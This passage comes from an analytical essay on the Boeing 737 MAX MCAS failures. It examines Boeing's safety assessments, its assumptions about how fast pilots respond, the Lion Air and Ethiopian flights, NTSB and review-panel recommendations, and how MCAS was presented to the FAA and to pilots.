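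People at Boeing did consider what the larger limit would do in a failure. Satcom Guru, who harshly criticizes the result, sees faulty reasoning in the safety analysis, which the engineers stated openly, but no concealment. If Boeing had redone the formal assessment with the same simulator method and the same assumptions about pilots, it could well have rated the hazard major again. It needed to start with the broken vane and trace all its effects.

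### High speed as the critical case

Boeing said it left the safety assessment at Revision C because high speed was the critical case for MCAS. A function takes the most severe rating it receives anywhere in the flight envelope. MCAS had been rated major in the high-speed tests and only minor in the new low-speed test, so its overall rating was still major.

The reasoning is valid if the minor rating is right. Boeing had some grounds for that rating, because the stabilizer has less effect at low airspeed. KNKT reports that in these tests Boeing let the false command run to its limit and beyond before the pilots began to recover, and that they could recover with the elevator alone.

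Boeing had rated a large stabilizer movement at low speed and a small one at high speed. But an aircraft speeds up as it noses down, so a false command at low speed could end as a large movement at high speed, which is worse than either case Boeing had rated. The slow-reaction simulator result in Revision D was a warning of this. Boeing still kept the rating of "major" because it assumed real crews would react faster.

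Rating each region of the flight envelope separately is a sensible way to organize the work, but it doesn't work when the failure can move the aircraft from one region to another, because then no single region contains the whole event.

### A worse failure that was already in the analysis

Boeing also had an analysis of single and multiple failures, which traced how faults in one system affected the rest of the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined one combination, in which the vane on one side fails completely and the vane on the other side gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated this combination catastrophic. It did not analyze lesser sensor failures separately. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update the analysis after introducing MCAS because no rating was worse than catastrophic.

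As a statement about severity, this is true. But the permitted probability depends on the rating, and a combination of two failures is far rarer than one. Take the vane's declared rate of 1 in 100,000 hours and assume, for simplicity, that it applies to both faults and that they are independent:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

The double failure is ten times rarer than the limit for catastrophic failures requires, and KNKT confirms that Boeing found it too improbable to count against the design. A single false reading, at the same declared rate, is 100,000 times more frequent than the double failure. If MCAS made this single failure catastrophic too, its rate would be 10,000 times the limit, and the acceptable result for the double failure would not show that the single failure was acceptable.

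The double failure was also dangerous for a different reason. The pilots would have three conflicting sets of airspeed and altitude readings and would not know which to believe. After a single false reading, they would still have one good set, so the single failure seemed less dangerous, and before MCAS it was. With MCAS, the same fault could also move the stabilizer, which the analysis of the double failure did not cover.

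The Changed Product Rule did not prompt anyone to re-examine the angle-of-attack sensors, because it covers only changes and the areas they affect. Boeing had carried the sensors over from the 737 NG, and MCAS depended on them but did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rule also cover "areas affecting a change", and gave the link between the sensors and MCAS as an example. With that wording, Boeing would have had to ask whether a sensor that was adequate for a stall warning was also adequate for a system that moved the horizontal stabilizer.

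### One activation or many

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly without cause, and concluded that it would be no worse than a single activation. They assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft back to where it had been after each activation, so every activation would start from the same position.

The conclusion holds only if the crew removes the whole of each movement. If MCAS adds c degrees each time and the pilot takes back r degrees, then after n rounds the stabilizer is out of position by:

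n × (c − r)

If a pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees that MCAS commands each time, 0.5 degrees remain, and after five rounds the remainder equals one full uncorrected command. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, reversing the same 80% would leave 0.12 degrees per round, and it would take 21 rounds to accumulate 2.5 degrees. Boeing could accept the assumption of perfect trimming while MCAS was weak, but after the redesign, the same percentage shortfall left about four times as much trim uncorrected.

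On the Lion Air flight, the captain trimmed enough to keep control through repeated MCAS activations. After he handed over, the first officer trimmed too little each time, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 the rules allow. KNKT also notes that a crew could have stopped the repetition by not using the trim switches at all, since only a pilot's trim input reset MCAS. A brief press of the switch could therefore be worse than none. Boeing considered only a crew that trimmed fully, so its assumption did not cover this case.

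KNKT concluded that Boeing should have reconsidered the effect of the failure, because repeated activations add to the crew's workload even while the crew is coping. On the FAA's scale, added workload alone can raise a failure from major to hazardous.

### The engineers' questions

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in December 2015, about three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could mislead MCAS or whether the software made some check. The g-force condition still gave partial protection then, so a fairly reassuring answer would have been justified. The redesign in March 2016 removed that condition, so such an answer was no longer justified. Boeing needed to ask the question again, but nothing in its process linked the question to the g-force condition.

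In June 2016, a test pilot complained about repeated trimming and an engineer asked about a faulty reading. Together, these two concerns describe what happened to both accident crews. But Boeing dealt with them separately, and neither answer covered a bent vane that kept triggering MCAS.

Participants in the 22 June review called the further changes minimal and ruled out more flight testing. That was fair for the change to a higher trigger angle. They also argued that MCAS was small compared with the other systems a false reading would disturb. This argument was weaker, because a pilot has to deal with all the systems at once. The relevant comparison was between a cockpit with all the other disturbances and the same cockpit with MCAS also moving the stabilizer.

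After the crashes, the FAA listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabilizer movement as the first three safety issues in its review. Boeing engineers knew about all three by the end of June 2016.

The way Boeing organized the work made it easy for such questions to be left unresolved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing kept its assumptions in coordination sheets, separate from the system it used to manage many of its other requirements. The panel saw no clear mechanism for checking that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed. Each system team also did both the design and the related safety assessment, and the panel could not identify an independent safety group that coordinated the analyses. So an engineer who doubted the rating would probably have had to persuade the team that had set it.

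## The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds

Boeing's rating of "major" for a false MCAS activation depended on how the pilots would respond. Explaining the rating to the NTSB in 2019, the company said pilots would readily notice an unwanted trim movement because the trim wheel turns, the flight path changes and the column grows heavier. It said they could return the aircraft to steady flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognize a stabilizer runaway, in which the motor keeps driving the stabilizer, and follow the procedure for it. In that procedure the pilot holds the column firmly, switches off the autopilot and autothrottle, sets the cutout switches and trims by hand.

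These are predictions about people, and a simple formula shows how much depended on them. Suppose that a false activation destroys the aircraft whenever the crew fails to respond in time:

rate of crashes = rate of false activations × share of crews that fail to respond

The limit for catastrophic failures is 1 in 1 billion flight hours. With one false activation per 10 million flight hours, roughly the vane's record in service, no more than 1 crew in 100 could fail without exceeding that limit. At the vane's declared failure rate of 1 in 100,000, no more than 1 in 10,000 could fail. The single-failure principle would have ruled out such a design anyway, but these figures show roughly how dependable pilots had to be.

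### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing allowed one second for recognizing the failure and three for reacting to it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced these numbers to FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot checking an aircraft's behavior after a malfunction must wait three seconds after the point of recognition before starting to recover. The wait represents the slower response of an ordinary pilot and makes the test harder to pass. Manufacturers seem to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

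A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no failure. The three-second figure also dates back at least to autopilot guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly because it was less reliable. Manufacturers have to justify the recognition time they assume only if it is less than one second, so they can assume one second without showing that it is long enough.

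The panel found no study that supported the figures, and several that suggested pilots take longer. In FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of active airline pilots also found substantially longer times than the guidance gives, even for events the pilots were expecting. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after being startled.

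Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about crews on all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The FAA's flight test guide told manufacturers to assume that a pilot will immediately trim away a heavy control force, so the force will not last for any significant time. The FAA therefore shares responsibility for the weak evidence behind the assumption. However, its safety-assessment guidance let manufacturers count on a correct response only if, among other conditions, they had designed the controls and warnings to minimize crew errors. Boeing could not show that it had met this condition for a false angle-of-attack reading without examining all the reading's effects in the cockpit.

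### The simulator sessions of 2012

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds might be too short. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed two of the company's test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch, had less help trimming the nose back up, and found the result catastrophic.

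The engineer asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react fast enough to justify a hazardous rating. The alternative was a catastrophic rating, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing chose hazardous. Its engineers recorded in the coordination sheets that this rating held given teamwork and training to recognize the runaway. They gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and warned that a reaction of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic.

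Two pilots are too few to establish a typical reaction time or to estimate how many crews would react slowly. But both were test pilots taking part in an assessment of this failure, so there was little reason to expect airline pilots to react faster.

In 2012 Boeing had a fair argument for setting aside the case of a pilot who reacted slowly. The simulated stabilizer kept moving until the pilot reacted, and in ten seconds at MCAS's rate it would travel 2.7 degrees. At the time, MCAS could command only 0.6 degrees, so a runaway of that size also required its limit to fail. After the redesign, MCAS could command almost that much movement at low speed with the limit working normally. The wind-up turn was a high-speed test, so its result does not apply directly to low speed, but it gave Boeing a good reason to repeat the test at low speed with a slow pilot.

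The warning about slow reactions stayed in the coordination sheets almost word for word. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it in six of them, two from 2015, two from 2016, one from 2017 and one from June 2018, when airlines had been flying the MAX for a year. At least four authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who make certification findings on the FAA's behalf, prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result. Boeing could not find a record of sharing any of the sheets with the agency, though someone may have mentioned the result in a conversation that was not recorded. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said he had not known of the result.

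The condition about training also stayed in the sheets, although Boeing had meanwhile asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Airline pilots would have to recognize the failure without knowing that MCAS existed.

### Three flights with a false reading

MCAS activated falsely on three airline flights, two of them consecutive flights by the same Lion Air aircraft. The table draws on accounts by the NTSB, which relied on preliminary accident reports, and by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

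| | Lion Air, the flight before | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane compared with right | About 20° too high | About 20° too high | About 59° too high |
| Warnings | Stick shaker for the whole flight; airspeed and altitude disagreements; a light for the column-feel system | Stick shaker; airspeed and altitude disagreements | Stick shaker; airspeed and altitude disagreements; master caution |
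| Length of first MCAS command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Activations | Several | Two, then more than 20 | Four |
| Crew's response | Trimmed against MCAS, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Trimmed against MCAS, but not fully at the end | Trimmed, used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the motor |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, 189 dead | Crashed, 157 dead |

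According to HeraldNet, the Ethiopian crew also heard a loud recorded voice warning "Don't sink", because the aircraft was too close to the ground.

None of the three crews stopped the first MCAS command within four seconds. It lasted nine or ten seconds on each flight, the full length of a low-speed command, so nobody interrupted it with the trim switches. The pilots may have pulled on the column sooner, which Boeing would have counted as a response, but pulling did not stop MCAS. The Ethiopian captain began to trim about three seconds after the stabilizer stopped moving and about 12 seconds after it started, three times as long as Boeing had assumed.

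The crew that landed safely did not behave as Boeing had predicted either. They trimmed against several MCAS commands before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer trim motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again, which stopped the nose-down trim. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

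On the next flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which suggests that the disagreeing instruments took up much of the crew's attention. After two MCAS commands, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This disabled MCAS, but the crew had no manual that explained why the commands had stopped. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again.

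The pattern of MCAS's commands probably made them harder to recognize. Boeing expected pilots to identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway. But MCAS paused between commands, and the aircraft responded when a pilot pressed the trim switch, which one would not expect in a runaway.

The Ethiopian crew came closest to the prescribed response but still crashed. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS command, so the aircraft was still out of trim after he fully countered the second. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim while they still had to pull on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which would have been possible only with the motor reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.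 The NTSB describes three automatic movements and the House committee counts four activations, probably because one command came while the motor was disconnected and had no effect.

With the motor cut out, pilots have to turn the trim wheel by hand, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster or further out of trim. That may be why the crew reconnected the motor. It is also why a pilot should trim the aircraft electrically before cutting out the motor, and the panel asked the FAA to check that the written procedure emphasized this enough. The panel also found that the training syllabus included a stabilizer runaway but did not specifically teach how speed affects the force on the wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

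### What the safety board recommended

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response. Boeing had never tested those alerts together with a false MCAS command. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," Dana Schulze, the board's director of aviation safety, told reporters, according to HeraldNet. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

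The NTSB drew on earlier research to explain that alerts competing for attention can exceed what a person can process. Pilots then concentrate on too little, respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. The board saw a parallel in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus whose crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them identify the blocked airspeed probes.

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure can cause, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. Because the same guidance was still in force, the makers of all other US-certified airliners should do the same, and the FAA should notify foreign regulators. The FAA should also develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. Finally, it should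 set design standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require those systems on airliners. The NTSB sent the report to the FAA on 26 September and asked for a response within 90 days.

As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found that nobody had a method for evaluating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but manufacturers did not have to use them.

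### Crews, training and maintenance

There is a serious case that the crews and airlines contributed to the crashes. An earlier Lion Air crew survived the failure using the existing procedure. The crew of flight 610 trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches before the aircraft was in trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also notes differences in pilot experience. US airlines generally can't hire pilots with fewer than 1,500 flight hours, while some other countries let co-pilots fly with a commercial license and far fewer hours. The panel thought maintenance might have contributed to the Lion Air crash, and Indonesian investigators later found that it had.

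These points help explain why one crew survived and two did not, but they do little to justify the hazard rating, which had to be valid for the pilots and mechanics who would work on the aircraft. Boeing sold the MAX worldwide and knew that crews' training varied. It also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to it as a new pilot.

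The NTSB accepts that training, operations and a pilot's previous experience all affect how well a crew responds, but says experts generally agree that aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences of any human error. With MCAS, Boeing relied on the pilot first, although its own instructions for safe design, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, called for engineers to consider removing a hazard, or reducing it through design features or warnings, before relying on the pilot. The review panel recommended that the FAA examine every hazard rated major where the crew's action is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

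### Between the crashes

Boeing and the FAA also relied on pilots after the first crash. Eight days after it, on 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order. It described repeated nose-down trim and listed the accompanying warnings. It required crews to use the existing runaway procedure and leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. One of the listed warnings, an alert that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, worked on fewer than a fifth of MAX aircraft.

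Neither document named MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the FAA removed the name from its draft directive. The agency later explained that a name missing from the pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency, when they needed to recognize a runaway rather than troubleshoot MCAS. That concern is reasonable for a checklist, but the directive was also the pilots' chance to learn about the system before an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS, required no training and relied on symptoms that differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

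The FAA had evidence that crews can fail to follow written instructions. After the Helios Airways crash of 2005, it ordered 737 crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an FAA inspector was later aboard a major US airline's 737 when the horn went off, and the crew did not put on their masks.

The FAA also estimated the risk of leaving the MAX in service. The panel explains that in such cases the agency calculates the risk to the fleet and to individuals while a correction is pending, then compares it with a guideline to decide how quickly airlines must act. On 3 December 2018, the agency estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct MCAS. Peter DeFazio, the chair of the House committee, said at a December 2019 hearing that the analysis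 assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond successfully within ten seconds.

The estimate is proportional to the share of crews assumed to fail, so a failure rate of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100 would give about 150 crashes. By December 2018 MCAS had activated falsely on two known flights, and one had crashed. If each crew had only a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the probability of at least one crash in two flights would be about 2%. The two flights therefore gave little support for a figure as low as 1 in 100, although they were a tiny sample, the FAA was examining them only because one had crashed, and the directive should have improved the odds for later crews.

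The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The panel later suggested that after a fatal crash the agency should accept only 10 to 25% of the risk it normally allows, because a second crash from the same cause does far more damage than the first.

In January 2019 Boeing proposed training pilots on MCAS only through written material. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS the same month. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a draft of the review dated 8 February identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violation of FAA regulations. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March.

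## How MCAS was presented to the regulator and to pilots

The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail 22 months after it had certified the aircraft. During certification, several groups within the agency each learned something about MCAS, but none seems to have had a full account of it. This was partly because the rules for derivative aircraft directed attention elsewhere. But Boeing had also described MCAS in modest terms, and it had strong financial reasons to keep the MAX looking like the previous 737.

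### What the rule for derivative aircraft left out

On 21 July 2012, three weeks after Boeing applied for certification, the FAA found that the 737-8 was a "significant" change from the previous model. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing therefore had to meet the regulations in force on the day it applied, for everything it changed and everything those changes affected. It could ask for an exception for areas the changes did not affect, or where meeting the newer regulation would add little to safety or be impractical. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the document setting out which rules applied listed 201 significant changes, 94 of them to the aircraft's systems. The document mentioned MCAS briefly, among the software changes to the flight control computer.

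One of the exceptions concerned cockpit alerts. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that the 737's alerts would not meet the current regulation, and that full compliance would threaten the program's budget and schedule and significantly affect pilot training. Boeing proposed to argue that compliance was impractical, and the FAA eventually accepted the argument. Some experts cited by the committee believe a central display might have reduced the confusion on the two accident flights.

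The angle-of-attack sensors did not need an exception, because they were unchanged and MCAS depended on them without affecting them. A reviewer who traces only what MCAS affects will examine the stabilizer, the control column and the pilot, but not the sensors.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule, so that reviewers would examine the areas that affect a change as well as those it affects. Such a review would be hard to limit, since nearly every system depends on electrical power and many depend on air data. The panel also recommended, more broadly, that the FAA presume a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise. According to the panel, the rule was meant to work this way from the start. Boeing instead presented each change separately, with the areas it affected, and showed that each met the relevant regulation.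 The rule does not clearly define "affect", and FAA officials gave the panel differing opinions about how to apply it.

The rule's wording only partly excuses Boeing and the FAA for overlooking the sensors. MCAS was itself a change, so Boeing had to assess how it could fail, and a false reading from its only sensor was an obvious way. A rule that covered the sensors would have given Boeing and the FAA a second reason to ask about them.

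The FAA calls a change "substantial" if it is so extensive that the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The panel found that the agency's guidance focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software, or in the roles of pilots and mechanics, as substantial. MCAS was new software, and it made the crew the main protection against a faulty vane, but one software function would hardly have justified a new certificate for the whole airliner. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules, and that the FAA's staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative.

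It is also unclear how much a new certificate would have helped. A special committee set up by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who all said that it would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to a Senate committee in June 2020 that this was "utterly incorrect", because the MAX had avoided many newer safety rules. The engineer has a good point about cockpit alerts, but the experts may be right about MCAS. Although a new certificate would have brought the sensors into the review, Boeing could still have rated the hazard using the same assumptions about pilots.

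### An addition to the speed trim system

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to the company's compliance database, they were concerned on 21 May that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because manuals and training had to change. They suggested looking into dropping the name and treating the function as part of a "revised speed trim".

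According to an email of 7 June summarizing the outcome, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. The group decided to keep using the name within Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the 737 NG's Speed Trim System. It also decided to make a technical presentation to the European regulator consistent with this description, and to check the plan with an authorized representative acting for the FAA, who agreed to it.

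Boeing later told the House committee that the team had reviewed the matter and recommended keeping the name MCAS. This is accurate but omits what the team decided to say outside the company. The committee acknowledges that no senior managers attended the meeting and that the plan might not mean much by itself. The plan is still unusually direct evidence of motive, because the employees wrote that they wanted to avoid additional certification work and training. But they wrote this almost three years before the redesign, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, so they cannot have been trying to conceal the more powerful version.

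Describing MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system was technically correct, since Boeing had built it into that system. But an FAA engineer who knew the 737 NG and assumed that MCAS behaved like the existing speed trim would have been wrong about what triggered it, how fast it moved the stabilizer, and whether pulling back on the column would stop it. Indonesian investigators said that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might similarly have mistaken its commands for ordinary speed trim.

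A November 2012 design memo shows a cockpit light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. At the October 2019 hearing, Boeing's John Hamilton said the company had deleted the light because the existing one for a speed trim failure would also cover MCAS. According to an internal email of May 2014, the hazard rating for a loss of MCAS would be minor if the crew received a warning and major if they did not. The separate light would not have warned pilots of a false activation, but it would have shown them that the aircraft had a system called MCAS.

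The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whom the committee quotes, found that Boeing's early briefings to the FAA contained limited information and presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. As a result, the FAA did not emphasize MCAS in its certification work, and its engineers did not discuss it with Boeing in more detail.

### Novelty and the missing issue paper

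When the FAA encounters a design feature that its rules do not clearly cover, it can open an issue paper, which records the positions of the agency and the manufacturer and how the manufacturer will show compliance. The FAA has to close every issue paper before it grants a certificate, so the two sides must reach a documented answer. The MAX had 88 issue papers, including eight on avionics systems, four on flight control systems and two on systems software, but none was specifically about MCAS.

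The panel considered MCAS novel both because it differed from the tanker's version and because it used the stabilizer, which normally trims the aircraft, to change how the control column felt. The regulations had never taken this use into account. The panel recommended that whenever a manufacturer uses a control surface in a new way, the FAA get directly involved and either consider an issue paper or write special conditions, which are additional safety requirements for features that existing rules do not adequately cover.

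The panel believes that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, the agency would probably have required an issue paper, and the resulting analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. This is plausible, but it depends on when the FAA did the analysis. In 2013 the agency would have been examining a function limited to 0.6 degrees, which was much less likely to overpower the elevator. If the issue paper had still been open in March 2016, Boeing would have had an obvious place to report the redesign, but if the FAA had already closed it, someone would have had to recognize that the redesign was important enough to reopen the question.

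The panel could not work out how Boeing and the FAA decided which matters to put before the agency's specialists. Other regulators have published criteria for this, typically based on how critical a feature is, whether it is novel and what past experience suggests. Without such criteria, a description that made MCAS sound familiar was more likely to keep it from the specialists.

MCAS also missed a review of how pilots would cope with it. A fairly recent regulation requires that cockpit equipment, both individually and in combination with other systems, let a trained crew do its work safely. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to this regulation, and nobody selected it for closer human factors study, so no one designed tests for that purpose. Such tests might have included the combination of alarms that Boeing never simulated.

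In May 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the House committee that MCAS seemed to be a safety-critical system. He was speaking after two crashes, when this was much easier to see. The committee believes that if the FAA had understood the system as a whole during certification, it would probably have classified MCAS as safety-critical and examined it much more closely.

### Documents that still described the earlier MCAS

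The committee's staff asked Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, whose job it was to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS. He replied that the certification plans would have to be updated. These plans set out how Boeing intends to show that each part of the aircraft complies with regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, after the redesign, Boeing had not updated the plans or some of the documents it delivered under them, including the preliminary safety assessment. These documents did not mention that MCAS now operated at low speed or that the aircraft needed it to meet the rules on stalls.

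The table shows what the main documents contained after March 2016.

| Document | Intended reader | Contents after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plans | FAA | No description of the low-speed function |
| Preliminary safety assessment | FAA | No description of the low-speed function |
| Summary of the hazard assessment | FAA | Lacked the detailed analysis and important assumptions |
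| Stabilizer safety assessment, submitted November 2016 | FAA | Failure analysis of the earlier MCAS |
| Coordination sheets | Boeing's engineers | Up to date, including the 2.5-degree limit |
| Pilots' operations manual | Airlines and pilots | Description of MCAS removed |

Of these documents, only the coordination sheets gave a current and reasonably full account of MCAS, and Boeing has no record of sharing them with the FAA. The FAA received the stabilizer assessment almost eight months after the redesign, so Boeing had had time to revise it.

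The summary of the hazard assessment also reached the FAA late, when the agency was about to authorize its own certification flight tests. The panel concluded that by then the FAA could no longer influence the design of MCAS.

A reader would have had to piece together how MCAS worked from several documents. Because the MAX was a derivative of the 737 NG, Boeing produced many of its documents by revising those for the NG, and it added the description of MCAS to them in fragments. Two certification plans covered the system. One dealt with the elevator and the stabilizer, which MCAS moved, and the other with the autopilot and the flight control computer, which ran the MCAS software. A reader would have needed both plans to work out how a bad sensor reading could affect the aircraft.

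After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded in a draft review that an independent reviewer could not have used the safety assessment alone to judge MCAS effectively or to understand its full function and its links with other systems.

The FAA had also divided the work among its own offices. Engineers and test pilots in the certification offices examined the design, while a separate Aircraft Evaluation Group considered how airline pilots would use the aircraft. The Flight Standardization Board, a group of specialists, evaluated Boeing's proposed training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification offices had not told the Aircraft Evaluation Group enough about MCAS for the group to understand what the system meant in airline service. The Flight Standardization Board had too little information to realize that anything was missing.

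### Training without a simulator

The FAA grades the training pilots need to move between related aircraft from Level A to Level E. At Level A, a pilot may only have to read a bulletin or highlighted pages in a manual. Level B covers minor differences in procedure, which pilots can learn from lectures or a computer course followed by a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training for the MAX.

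Teal told the House committee that this was a "design objective". On 4 May 2013, a few weeks before the meeting about the name, he had included it in a list of 14 significant open issues sent to senior engineers. One of the concerns was that adding MCAS had required a change to the autopilot.

Boeing had a lot of money at stake. In December 2011 it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. It had also agreed to cover the airline's direct training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator. Southwest had 34 MAX aircraft when the FAA grounded the type and planned to have nearly 400 by 2026. If the $1 million payment applied to all of them, Boeing could have owed Southwest almost $400 million.

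Airlines would also have struggled to find enough simulators. In January 2020 Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If two pilots shared each four-hour session and each simulator ran for 20 hours a day, a simulator could take ten pilots a day. Southwest would need about 11 months to give every pilot one session, and American about 14, even if they used the simulators for nothing else. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned the program's leaders that training above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because of the shortage.

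Boeing promised limited pilot training before the FAA had decided what to require. In slides prepared for Ethiopian Airlines in March 2014, Boeing described the training as limited to Level B, with a small note that this was pending certification. In July 2014 it announced in a press release, without that caveat, that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016.

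Meanwhile, the FAA raised a concern in one of the issue papers that many changes to the aircraft's systems, taken together, might require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that its earlier derivative projects offered no precedent for considering the combined effect and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016, two months before the redesign of MCAS.

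MCAS was one of several systems on the MAX that threatened the goal of avoiding simulator training. In 2015, FAA staff believed that several others would require it. It is therefore hard to say whether a full account of MCAS would have changed the outcome, though it would have strengthened the case for simulator training. In the end, the FAA approved a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours.

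Boeing continued to resist simulator training for MAX pilots after certification. In June 2017 Forkner persuaded an airline not to require it. That December, he boasted in a message that talking airlines out of it had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

### The request to remove MCAS from the manual

Boeing had told Southwest about MCAS before it began keeping the system from its customers. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave the airline a 75-page presentation on pilot training, with two slides on MCAS. According to the slides, MCAS pushed the nose down at a high angle of attack, near a stall, and moved the trim wheel only a little. This was a fair account of the version that existed then. The pilots' unions at Southwest and American say their members did not learn about MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

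According to the committee's timeline, the redesign was approved at 8:00 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 a.m., Forkner emailed an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the operations manual and the training material. He described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew" and wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

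The email's description was reasonable for the original MCAS. It was only partly wrong for the new version, which would still activate only near a stall as long as its sensor worked, and airliners seldom come near a stall. But with a false sensor reading, the new version could activate in ordinary flight and turn the trim wheel for more than nine seconds, which would not be transparent to the crew. The email described only how MCAS behaved when working properly, although pilots most needed to know how it could malfunction.

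The committee could not interview Forkner or establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote the email. A jury later acquitted him of fraud charges over what he had told the FAA. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, both thought someone should have told Forkner and the other technical pilots, but neither was certain that anyone had. Whatever Forkner knew, the official based the decision on outdated information. In January 2017, almost ten months after the redesign, Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables listing differences between the 737 NG and the MAX.

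The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process to ensure that specialists in certification, operations, maintenance and human factors all agreed to the deletion. Regulations require an aircraft's flight manual, which the FAA approves, to contain the operating procedures. But FAA guidance had allowed Boeing to put most of them in the separate operations manual, which the FAA does not approve. The panel recommended a documented process for deciding what goes into each manual, in which every discipline must consent before anyone removes a system's description.

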